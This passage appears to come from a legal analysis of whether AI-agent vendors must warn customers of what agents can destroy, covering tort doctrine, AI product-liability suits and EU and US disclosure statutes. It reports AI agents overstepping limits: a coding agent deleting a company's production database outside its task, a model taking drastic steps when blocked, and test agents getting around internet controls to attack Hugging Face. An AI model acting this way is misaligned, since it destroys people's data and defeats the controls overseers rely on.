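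Liriano offered no evidence that a warning would have made a difference. The Second Circuit reasoned that Hobart was negligent because leaving out this kind of warning tends to cause this kind of injury. The accident was therefore enough to support Liriano's claim unless Hobart produced evidence that a warning would have made no difference, and Hobart had produced none. The court took this reasoning from a 1920 case about a car that hit an unlit buggy after dark.

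The comparison with the buggy is weak, because a driver who is watching the road will notice a light, but a worker can use a machine for years without reading its label. Bowbeer and Killoran add that Liriano couldn't read English, which the court's opinion doesn't mention, and that the grinder had once carried a different safety label that had come off.

Some courts apply a "heeding presumption". They assume that the claimant would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the seller produces evidence to the contrary. The seller might show that the claimant had ignored similar warnings or already knew about the danger.

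Earlier experiments give some idea of how realistic this assumption is. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that something is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The relevant people are those who acted unsafely without the warning, because they might get hurt and sue. If 70% of people act unsafely without a label and 30% do so with it, the label would have changed the behaviour of 40 of those 70, or 57%. The table applies the same calculation to the experiments' results, assuming that the better warning made nobody less careful.

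| Warning | Unsafe choices without it | Unsafe choices with it | Share it would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label asking for safe use | 70% | 30% | 57% |
| Average label asking people to cut down or stop | 59% | 41% | 31% |
| Agent prompt with a consequence summary instead of a short description | 55.0% | 24.2% | 56% |
| Chrome warning with new text and new design | 69.1% | 41.7% | 40% |
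| Chrome warning with new text only | 69.1% | 67.9% | 2% |

By this measure, the presumption is right slightly more often than not for two of the five warnings, and almost always wrong for the last. The figures for claimants may be even lower, since people who have accidents are probably less attentive than average. But the presumption applies to adequate warnings, and a court might not consider a warning adequate if it had as little effect as Chrome's new text.

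Courts may keep the presumption even if they doubt that people read labels. In *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), New Jersey's Supreme Court conceded that the presumption had little empirical support but adopted it on policy grounds. The presumption gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to warn. It also spares juries from relying on a claimant's self-serving account of what they would have done if warned, or from guessing when the claimant has died. The presumption is also arguably fair, because the seller created the uncertainty by leaving out the warning, and an earlier Restatement allowed sellers who did warn to assume that users would read and heed the warning.

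Montana's Supreme Court rejected the presumption in *Riley v. American Honda* (1993), partly because people often fail to read warnings or ignore the ones they read. Nevada's Supreme Court did the same in *Rivera v. Philip Morris* (2009), because claimants there must prove causation themselves. It also preferred encouraging safer products to relying on warnings. Bowbeer and Killoran's worry about needless warnings applies here too, because a company that expects to lose whenever a label is missing has reason to add labels nobody will read.

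New York's position is unsettled. The judge at Dummitt's trial told the jury to presume that Dummitt would have heeded a warning unless the evidence showed otherwise. The valve maker challenged the presumption itself only on appeal, which was too late, so the state's highest court did not decide whether the instruction was proper. The court did stress that the claimant still bears the burden of proving causation.

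The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce evidence than as a description of how people behave. But a seller needs a fair chance to rebut it, and good evidence can be hard to find. The valve maker wanted an admiral to testify that the Navy would have kept any warning from reaching Dummitt. The trial judge did not allow the testimony because the admiral had started working on Navy purchasing more than ten years after Dummitt's exposure ended. A company that can test two versions of a warning on its users, as Google did, could offer a jury much better evidence. The same test could help the claimant by showing that the company knew a clearer warning would have worked.

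## Does the duty to warn cover an agent that deletes a customer's data?

No US court appears to have answered this question. Crane contacted lawyers within about a day of the PocketOS deletion, but neither he nor any other customer seems to have sued over data that an agent deleted. A customer who sued would have to rely on rules that judges developed mostly for injured people. The biggest obstacle would probably be a rule that leaves most purely financial losses to contract law.

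### Is an agent a product?

Strict liability for a missing warning applies to products, and courts long treated software as a service. A customer with a complaint about a program usually had to rely on the agreement that came with it. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how recent cases are changing this.

The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that the app was a product for her claims about design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed.

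The court also let Garcia's failure-to-warn claim proceed. The company had objected that she didn't claim to read warnings habitually. The court didn't require her to claim this at that stage, because she had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether she would have done so.

The court's distinction would help a customer whose agent deleted a database, because the complaint would be about something the software did, such as sending a deletion request without asking, rather than about an idea. But *Garcia* is one trial court's ruling on whether a case could go ahead. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this may give claimants false hope.

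*Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) reports that judges increasingly assess one software feature at a time, such as a default setting, much as they would a guardrail on a machine. Courts may therefore not need to decide whether all software is a product. In the PocketOS case, a judge could examine the missing confirmation step without classifying the rest of Railway's cloud service.

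A claimant can also sue for ordinary negligence. McWaters and Stubblefield cite a 2023 California ruling that social media platforms weren't products but that their users could still bring negligence claims. In March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent. At least in New York, a failure-to-warn claim is much the same in negligence as in product liability, so a customer could fail to show that an agent is a product and still have a case.

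The cases against OpenAI haven't settled this question. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a 16-year-old alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI blames the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

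In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The title is administrative, so it is weak evidence for McWaters and Stubblefield's view that courts are embracing product liability claims against AI companies. In April a federal judge refused to pause a related suit that includes a failure-to-warn claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That order decided only whether the case should wait for the state proceedings.

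In a federal suit in Florida over a mass shooting, OpenAI also disputes that it had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. More rulings will follow. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight new suits by states and five by private claimants in a single week of October.

The private cases that have progressed furthest concern injuries to people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the motion to group them involve deaths, and the others in the group allege psychological harm. A company that lost a database could cite these cases on whether software is a product, but they don't help with a claim for lost data.

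### The economic loss rule

If a machine stops working and its owner loses a week's sales, the owner usually can't sue the maker for negligence. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money generally has to rely on the contract. The reasoning is that a buyer and a seller can agree in advance who bears that risk and set the price to match. Allowing a negligence claim as well would give the buyer protection they hadn't paid for.

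The US Supreme Court adopted the economic loss rule for maritime cases in *East River* (1986), after faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves. Most states follow the rule, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Economic Loss Regional Update*. Calling the agent a service wouldn't necessarily avoid it, because the Indiana Supreme Court applied the rule to defective services too in *Gunkel v. Renovations, Inc.* (2005).

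The rule has an exception for damage to "other property". In *Saratoga Fishing* (1997), the first owner of a fishing boat added a skiff, a net and spare parts, then sold it. The boat later caught fire and sank, and the second owner sued its maker. The Supreme Court held that the additions were other property, so the second owner could sue over them but not over the boat itself. Cozen O'Connor summarises the test as treating everything as other property except the product that the manufacturer put on the market and the first user bought.

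On that definition, PocketOS's database seems comparable to the net, because Cursor and Anthropic didn't supply it and it had value of its own. Railway could argue that the database was part of its storage product, since PocketOS kept it on a Railway volume, but the net didn't become part of the boat by being aboard it.

### Is deleted data "other property"?

Courts have mostly not treated data as other property, though the Supreme Court treated fishing nets that way. In *Rockport Pharmacy, Inc. v. Digital Simplistics, Inc.* (1995), the Eighth Circuit reversed a jury's negligence verdict against the company that supplied a pharmacy's computer system, treating the pharmacy's loss as economic. Other courts have similarly held that data lost when a disk or server fails isn't other property.

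An agent's deletion differs from those cases in one important way. When a disk fails, the data is lost with the product that held it, but Cursor's software kept working while it destroyed data on another company's servers.

The vendor might instead rely on a case in which a contractor's faulty machine destroyed microchips that a company had sent for programming. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1997) held that the chips didn't fall within the exception, because their owner had only lost the benefit of its bargain with the contractor. An agent that ruins the file it was editing closely resembles that machine. The comparison is weaker for PocketOS, because nobody had asked its agent to do anything with the production database. A customer may therefore have a stronger claim when an agent deletes data outside its task than when it does the task badly.

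A negligence claim can also fail because the duty came only from a contract. In *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC* (2020), an engineering firm had paid an IT company $15,864 a year for services that included backups. Part of a server failed, and the firm permanently lost data because the IT company hadn't backed it up properly. The firm put its losses in the millions. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire rejected the firm's negligence claim because the duty to back up the data came only from the contract. The contract also excluded most of the losses, and the firm recovered $40,000.

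The New Hampshire court left open another claim, for customers who signed a contract because of a careless false statement. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that could stop destructive actions. If he chose Cursor because of that promise and it was false, he might have a stronger claim based on the promise than on the lack of a warning. The drawback is that vendors could reduce their risk of such claims by disclosing less.

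A customer's best precedent is probably a February 2026 Massachusetts ruling, excerpted in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026). An attacker had deleted all of Calvary Design Team's cloud data. Calvary paid a $4 million ransom to recover it, according to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*, then sued its IT consultant and its storage vendor. Both defendants relied on cases in which thieves had copied data and left the originals in place. Judge Barry-Smith replied that Calvary had lost its data completely, "albeit temporarily", and that this loss was tangible enough to count as property damage.

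PocketOS also lost its data completely for a time, and Railway's later recovery of the data wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim based on this reasoning. But Barry-Smith only refused to dismiss the negligence claims, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge. The consultant's contract also excluded compensation for lost data, which Barry-Smith said seriously restricted what Calvary could recover from the consultant on its contract claim and possibly on others.

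ProgramBusiness' *US District Court Upholds Insurance Claim Following Cyber Attack* describes an insurance dispute in which a court also treated lost data as physical loss. The insurer had called the data an "intangible asset". The decision depended on the wording of a policy, so it is weaker support than Calvary's.

The car rental companies that used PocketOS would have a harder time suing for negligence. They lost bookings and working hours because they couldn't use a supplier's software. A car dealership in Illinois was in a similar position after a cyberattack on CDK Global, which supplied its software. When the dealership's insurer sued CDK, a court called the loss purely economic and barred the negligence claim, according to White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation*. The rental companies could reply that their own customer records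 had disappeared, but they'd have to show that they owned those records.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest recent dispute over faulty software with wide reach began in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued in Georgia, claiming over $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike argued that the economic loss rule limited Delta to claims under their contract.

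In May 2025 Judge Ellerbe let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, against CrowdStrike. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. Ellerbe also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates, so its complaint is a little like that of a customer whose agent does something the customer has forbidden.

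The ruling only allowed Delta to continue with these claims. The US government has since closed a separate investigation of Delta itself, iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported in June 2026. United may have recovered its losses without a court ruling. Its insurer told a federal court that other parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, but the insurer was trying to avoid paying.

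Delta's case against CrowdStrike shows that a large customer's claim over faulty software can survive an initial motion to dismiss. It is a poor guide to the duty to warn, because Delta mainly complains that CrowdStrike should have tested the update. A warning that updates sometimes fail would have helped Delta little once its computers had crashed.

### Who had to warn whom?

Suppose a court accepted that PocketOS had lost property. It would then have to decide which company should have warned it, and of what.

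| Party | Danger it could have warned about | Who needed the warning | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model may take drastic steps when something blocks it | Cursor and its customers | It published the finding, and Cursor could pass it on |
| Cursor | Written rules may not stop a call to an outside service | PocketOS | Developers should know this |
| Railway | The token can delete production data and its backups | PocketOS | Its documentation covered the backups |
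| PocketOS | One deletion could take bookings offline | Car rental companies | It didn't know what the token could do |

Anthropic would probably cite the rule from the Special Electric asbestos case, which lets a supplier depend on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on a warning. Cursor builds its product on models like Claude and should have known what the Opus 4.6 system card contained. But Anthropic would need evidence that it had actually and reasonably relied on Cursor, such as a contract term requiring Cursor to tell its customers. Publishing a long technical report might not be enough. Anthropic sells Claude Code itself, so it has no intermediary to rely on for that product.

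Cursor can't easily disclaim responsibility for the model's behavior, because its agent needs a model to work, much as the valves in the New York asbestos case needed seals. The agent is less dependent on Railway because it can work with many cloud providers, just as Goodyear's tyre fitted many rims. A court might therefore not expect Cursor to know the rules for every provider's tokens. But Cursor could still have warned customers that the agent may use any token it can read.

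Railway is in the weakest position on this point because the danger was in its own product. A person with the same token could have deleted the same volume, so a warning about what the token could do would have been useful even if the agent was "rogue", as Railway's chief executive called it.

Even if PocketOS won, a jury could put most of the fault on PocketOS. The first jury in Luis Liriano's case put 95% of the liability on the supermarket where he used the unguarded grinder. A defendant would compare the supermarket to PocketOS, which chose to let an agent run irreversible commands without a person's approval.

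### Do professional developers already know?

A software company's claim could fail in California, where a seller needn't warn trained professionals about dangers they should already know. Any competent developer knows that a command can delete a database and that a powerful token is dangerous if misused.

The answer depends on how specifically a court describes the danger. Crane knew that tokens could be dangerous, but he says he didn't know that this one could delete a volume. Special Electric lost on a similar distinction between general and specific knowledge. CX Today's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* also quotes Crane as saying his setup was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". If he can prove that, a vendor will struggle to argue that he should have known better.

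Anthropic's tester study complicates the defence because the professional testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. A vendor that knows of this result can't safely assume that professionals will protect themselves. But the study measured whether people noticed a danger, while the legal test is what people with their training should know. A tester can know what a deletion command does and still approve it after fifty prompts.

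A customer could cite the study to show that Anthropic knew approval prompts were a weak safeguard, but Anthropic could cite it to argue that another warning in the prompt would have changed nothing. The customer's best reply would be to propose a different warning, such as one at setup that recommends a sandbox or a narrower token. Like the detour sign in *Liriano*, this warning would point people to a safer way to do the job.

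The study is better evidence in a case about a loss after August 2026, when Anthropic published it, than in one about the PocketOS deletion four months earlier. In states that recognise a duty to warn after the sale, a vendor that learns of a danger may have to tell existing customers about it. A vendor whose software already displays notices to its users could hardly claim it had no way to reach them.

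### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The July attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

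Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta's allegation most relevant to disclosure is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public about only 27.

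OpenAI hasn't conceded the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

This isn't a failure-to-warn claim, though some of the same facts could matter in one.

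| | California's suit | A customer's failure-to-warn claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The state | The customer who lost data |
| Legal basis | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | Negligence or product liability |
| Main allegation | OpenAI endangered and misled the public | The vendor didn't warn of a specific danger |
| Harm | An attack on another company during testing | Loss of the customer's data in ordinary use |
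| Remedy | Court orders, penalties and surrender of profits | Compensation |

Bonta doesn't have to show that a particular customer would have read and followed a warning. The economic loss rule also doesn't bar a state from seeking penalties and court orders. A win for California therefore wouldn't establish that agent vendors owe customers compensation for deleted data.

If OpenAI did keep most of these incidents from the public, its internal records might still help a customer prove in a later claim that the company knew its agents could exceed their instructions. The customer would have to connect those records to the product that caused the loss, because experimental models in a hacking test may behave differently from an agent that edits a customer's files.

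Some customers could also bring their own deception claims. Barry-Smith let Calvary pursue one under Massachusetts law alongside its negligence claims. Such a claim fits a misleading promise about guardrails better than it fits a vendor's silence.

### Do agents need new liability rules?

Many legal scholars think AI systems are too unpredictable for existing law. Herbosch surveys their proposals in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) and disagrees with most of them. Henson would extend to AI systems the strict liability that applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Lai would make AI systems legal persons, as companies are, and Shrestha would have courts use a new balancing test. Chagal-Feferkorn favours a special regime for only some systems.

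Herbosch argues that courts have dealt with similar uncertainty before, as in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Herbosch would keep the existing law and make limited changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The Article also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from people who have no say in its use, which would put PocketOS in a different position from the drivers whose bookings disappeared.

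The PocketOS case supports Herbosch's view on predictability. Nobody could have predicted the exact command, but Anthropic had already documented this kind of behaviour. A court could decide whether somebody should have passed on that information without needing a new theory of AI.

Under strict liability, a customer wouldn't have to prove that a vendor was careless. But the economic loss rule limits strict liability claims as well as negligence claims, so strict liability alone wouldn't solve the problem of lost data. A legislature could do more for customers like PocketOS by declaring that destroyed data counts as damaged property, as the EU has done for data that isn't used professionally.

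## What do current statutes require vendors to disclose?

None of the main EU and US statutes that apply to AI agents requires a vendor to tell a business customer what its agent could destroy. The most detailed disclosure rules cover other kinds of AI or have not yet taken effect. The duties that apply today mostly concern security incidents and misleading claims.

### Instructions for high-risk AI

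The EU's AI Act has a long list of things a vendor must tell deployers, but only about systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, requires the vendor to supply clear instructions that include at least:

- the system's intended purpose, capabilities and limits
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
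- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures that let people oversee the system
- planned changes, necessary maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs

The entry on accuracy comes closest to requiring the failure rate a deployer needs, but a vendor could report that its system completes 95% of tasks without mentioning how often it deletes something during the other 5%. The entry on risks doesn't cover data loss in itself. A vendor would have to disclose that its system might delete patient records if that could endanger someone's health, but not that it might delete a shop's sales records.

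The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that following the instructions could still create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must stop using the system and inform the vendor or distributor and the regulator. Because the instructions have legal force, if they required a trained person to approve every deletion, the deployer would have to arrange it, even though approval prompts are a weak safeguard.

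Articles 13 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed both in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems with a high-risk use and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that have their own EU safety rules. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer Handbook* puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Vendors that breach Article 13 face the same maximum.

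### Why most coding agents aren't high-risk

An ordinary coding or office agent will probably stay outside these rules even after 2027. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts from the purpose the vendor specifies. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Operator Obligations 2026 Compliance Guide* describes most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act: recruitment, managing workers, judging creditworthiness, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system. The Act's list doesn't include writing software. The guide adds that a general model used to draft emails isn't high-risk, but becomes high-risk in an agent that screens job candidates.

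An agent's reach has little effect on whether the Act classes it as high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants would be high-risk even if it couldn't change any files, while the agent that deleted PocketOS's production database would not be. That makes sense for a law concerned mainly with people's safety and rights, but it means the Act's best disclosure rule covers few of the products that delete customers' files.

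### What a model's developer must tell an agent's vendor

Another part of the AI Act does apply to coding agents, but it places the duty on the developer of the underlying model. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build the models into their own products. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though the developer may protect its trade secrets. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

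This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. myctrl.tools' *Art. 53 General-Purpose AI Model Obligations* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the disclosure, including the tasks the model is meant for, how it can interact with outside software, the tools needed to integrate it, and where its training data came from. The list has no entry for failure modes or error rates, so a developer would have to treat them as "limitations". Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes takes steps its user wouldn't approve looks like such a limitation. The test results go into a separate file that the developer must give regulators on request.

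Article 53 requires a company like Anthropic to give documentation to a company like Cursor, but doesn't require Cursor to pass any of it on to its customers, so even complete documentation might never reach the deployer.

### Compensation for deleted files in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who pays after a loss. It doesn't require vendors to publish anything, but it limits how far a warning can protect them. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start a day earlier. Each member state implements the directive through its own law.

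The European Union's product liability directive treats software as a product, while US courts have not settled the question. The recitals, or introductory paragraphs, of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a pre-publication text of the law, include software used through the cloud and treat a company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer.

The new rules apply less clearly to agents that were already on sale. An update can bring an older product under them only if it is a "substantial modification". Where no product safety rule defines that term, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. An update that let an agent delete files without asking might qualify, though the vendor could argue that it had planned for more autonomy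 from the start.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. Courts must consider its instructions and labelling among other factors, but according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability by listing everything that might go wrong. If a consumer asks an agent to renumber some pages and it deletes the folder, a line in the documentation about possible mistakes probably won't protect the vendor from liability. The vendor would have a better case if the consumer had switched off every safeguard after reading exactly what that would expose.

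Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, and the recitals give the example of a machine user who loses concentration. A user clicking through their fiftieth approval prompt is in a similar position. A court can reduce the compensation if the customer was partly at fault, but another company's contribution doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the customer. A vendor can't exclude or limit this liability in its contract, and member states can't cap it.

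Consumers have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard without the vendor's records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. For an agent, the evidence might include session logs and internal error rates, which would be more than most vendors publish, but consumers would get it only after losing their files.

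The largest restriction concerns whose data counts. Only individuals can claim, and only for data that they don't use for work. Suppose an agent destroys a folder because of a defect, and a specialist charges €2,000 to restore it:

| Who lost the folder | What it held | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer | Family photos | €2,000 |
| A freelancer | A calendar for both work and home | None |
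| A company | Any files | None |

The freelancer's position is odd because the directive does cover physical property used for both work and private life. If a defective product ruined the freelancer's laptop, the freelancer could claim for the laptop but not for the calendar on it. Legislators justify the stricter rule for data by citing the risk of too many lawsuits. Consumers may also get nothing if they can restore the files from a backup for free, since they would have no financial loss.

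The company has to rely on its contract or on other national law. The directive doesn't affect those claims, but it also doesn't prevent a vendor from limiting them.

### Security instructions and incident reports

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more useful to business customers because it covers products regardless of who buys them. It applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It also covers remote processing that the product needs, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. A coding agent that customers install fits this definition, but it is less clear whether an agent that exists only as a website does.

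From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must supply clear instructions, keep them available for at least ten years and name a contact that isn't only an automated tool. Under the Act's Annex II, the instructions must include the product's main functions and security properties, the steps for using it securely, and how changes to it can affect the security of data. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to "significant cybersecurity risks".

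Together with Article 13, this is the closest current legislation comes to the six items a deployer needs:

| What a deployer needs to know | AI Act, Article 13 | Cyber Resilience Act, Annex II |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's default reach | Not listed | Partly, under security properties |
| What it can do there | Partly, under capabilities | Partly, under main functions |
| Who can undo the damage | Not listed | Not listed |
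| How it fails, and how often | Partly, under accuracy and risks | Partly, but no rates |
| Which safeguards the software enforces | Partly, under oversight measures | Partly, under security properties |
| What each setting changes | Not listed | Partly, under changes that affect data |

The scope of the Annex II instructions would depend on whether an accidental deletion counts as a cybersecurity risk. The Act defines such a risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and doesn't require an attacker. But a "significant" risk must have a high likelihood of an incident with severe effects. A vendor whose agent wipes a database once in 100,000 sessions could argue that this is too rare to require disclosure.

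The Act also has design rules that apply from the same date, including a requirement for a secure default configuration. That requirement may do more good than the instructions, since most of the coding agents that Zhong and colleagues examined had no sandbox on by default. Products on the market by 11 December 2027 are exempt from both the design rules and the instructions requirement unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

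Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report to the authorities when an attacker exploits a flaw in their product or a severe incident affects its security. This duty also covers older products. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the event and any steps they can take to limit the damage.

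If an attacker uses a flaw in an agent to make it delete files, the manufacturer clearly has to report it. It is less clear whether manufacturers must report accidents. The first warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, which implies that some reportable incidents are accidents. But an incident counts as severe only if it affects the product's ability to protect important data or involves malicious code. An incident in which an agent misuses permissions its customer gave it may not meet that test. A broken safeguard, like the fault in Cursor's Plan Mode, fits the test much better.

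A manufacturer that breaks the rules on instructions or reports can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €250 million. None of that money would go to the customer who lost data, but the breach could help a consumer's claim. Under the liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

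### Statutes in the United States

US law does more to stop vendors from making false claims than to require them to disclose facts. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The agency uses this test to protect small businesses as well as consumers.

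A vendor that says nothing about deletions will usually be safe under this rule, but one that advertises guardrails against destructive actions must make sure they work as described and mention any exception if leaving it out would make the claim misleading. This is the federal rule closest to Crane's complaint about Cursor's guardrails, but he couldn't sue under it because only the government can enforce Section 5. The FTC can order a company to stop, and can generally seek fines only if the company breaks an order or a specific rule. Many states have their own bans on deception that let customers sue.

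California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If PocketOS sued Cursor in California, Cursor couldn't use that defense, but it could still argue that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. AB 316 requires no disclosure and sets no fine, though a vendor that can't use this defense has more reason to explain the agent's limits in advance.

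Colorado comes closer to a duty to inform deployers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI law with SB 26-189 in May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. It will require developers to give deployers technical documentation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes.

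But the law covers only tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the law usually won't cover a coding agent. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that it voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own violations.

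### Voluntary guidance

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published as guidance in January 2026, deals with agents more directly than these statutes do. It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, choosing the points at which a person must approve an action, testing the agent, and informing and training its users. It also suggests considering whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible.

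Those last two questions match two of the six items, and the EU's lists leave out reversibility. But the framework is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that deploy agents. A deployer could use it to decide what to ask a vendor, though the vendor wouldn't have to answer.

### A coding agent sold to a small company

Suppose a vendor sells the same coding agent to two ten-person software companies, one in Lyon and one in Denver. In December 2026, these laws require the vendor to:

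- tell the Lyon company if an attack on a flaw in the agent, or a severe security incident, affects it, and explain any steps it can take to limit the damage
- avoid misleading the Denver company, for example by advertising that the agent "can't touch production" without adding that it can if it finds the right token

French law also bans misleading advertising, so the vendor would be unwise to make that claim in Lyon either.

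The vendor doesn't have to tell either company what the agent can delete by default, how often it deletes the wrong files or whether anyone can restore them, unless its other claims make the omission misleading. If the vendor builds on another company's model, it is entitled to documentation about the model's limitations but doesn't have to pass it on.

From 11 December 2027, the Lyon company should also receive the security instructions in Annex II, if the agent is new to the market or the vendor has substantially modified it by then. The Denver company will have no such right, though a vendor that has written them for the Lyon company could send them to Denver at almost no cost.

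## When does a disclosure only shift blame?

A disclosure only shifts blame if it makes the customer easier to hold responsible without making a loss less likely or smaller. A vendor that sells to those two companies in Lyon and Denver can avoid disclosing most of what its agent could destroy, but its contract will probably state clearly who pays for the damage. That contract term is also a disclosure, and often an accurate one. It moves the loss from the vendor to the customer, but the agent can still delete the same files.

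### Contract terms

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, now also sells sandboxes for AI agents and an AI assistant called Gordon. Under its subscription agreement, last updated on 26 August 2026, customers accept that everything an agent does happens "at Customer's direction and under Customer's control". They take sole responsibility for the results, "regardless of whether the action was anticipated, authorized in advance, or foreseeable".

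The agreement also excludes compensation for lost data and limits Docker's total liability to the fees the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If an agent working for the customer harms someone else and that person sues Docker, the customer must defend the claim and pay any damages, even if the agent was running inside a Docker sandbox.

Suppose a company pays Docker $12,000 a year, and an agent deletes data that costs $200,000 to rebuild:

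- under the disclaimer, Docker pays nothing
- if a court refused to enforce the disclaimer, the limit would still hold Docker's payment to $12,000, or 6% of the loss

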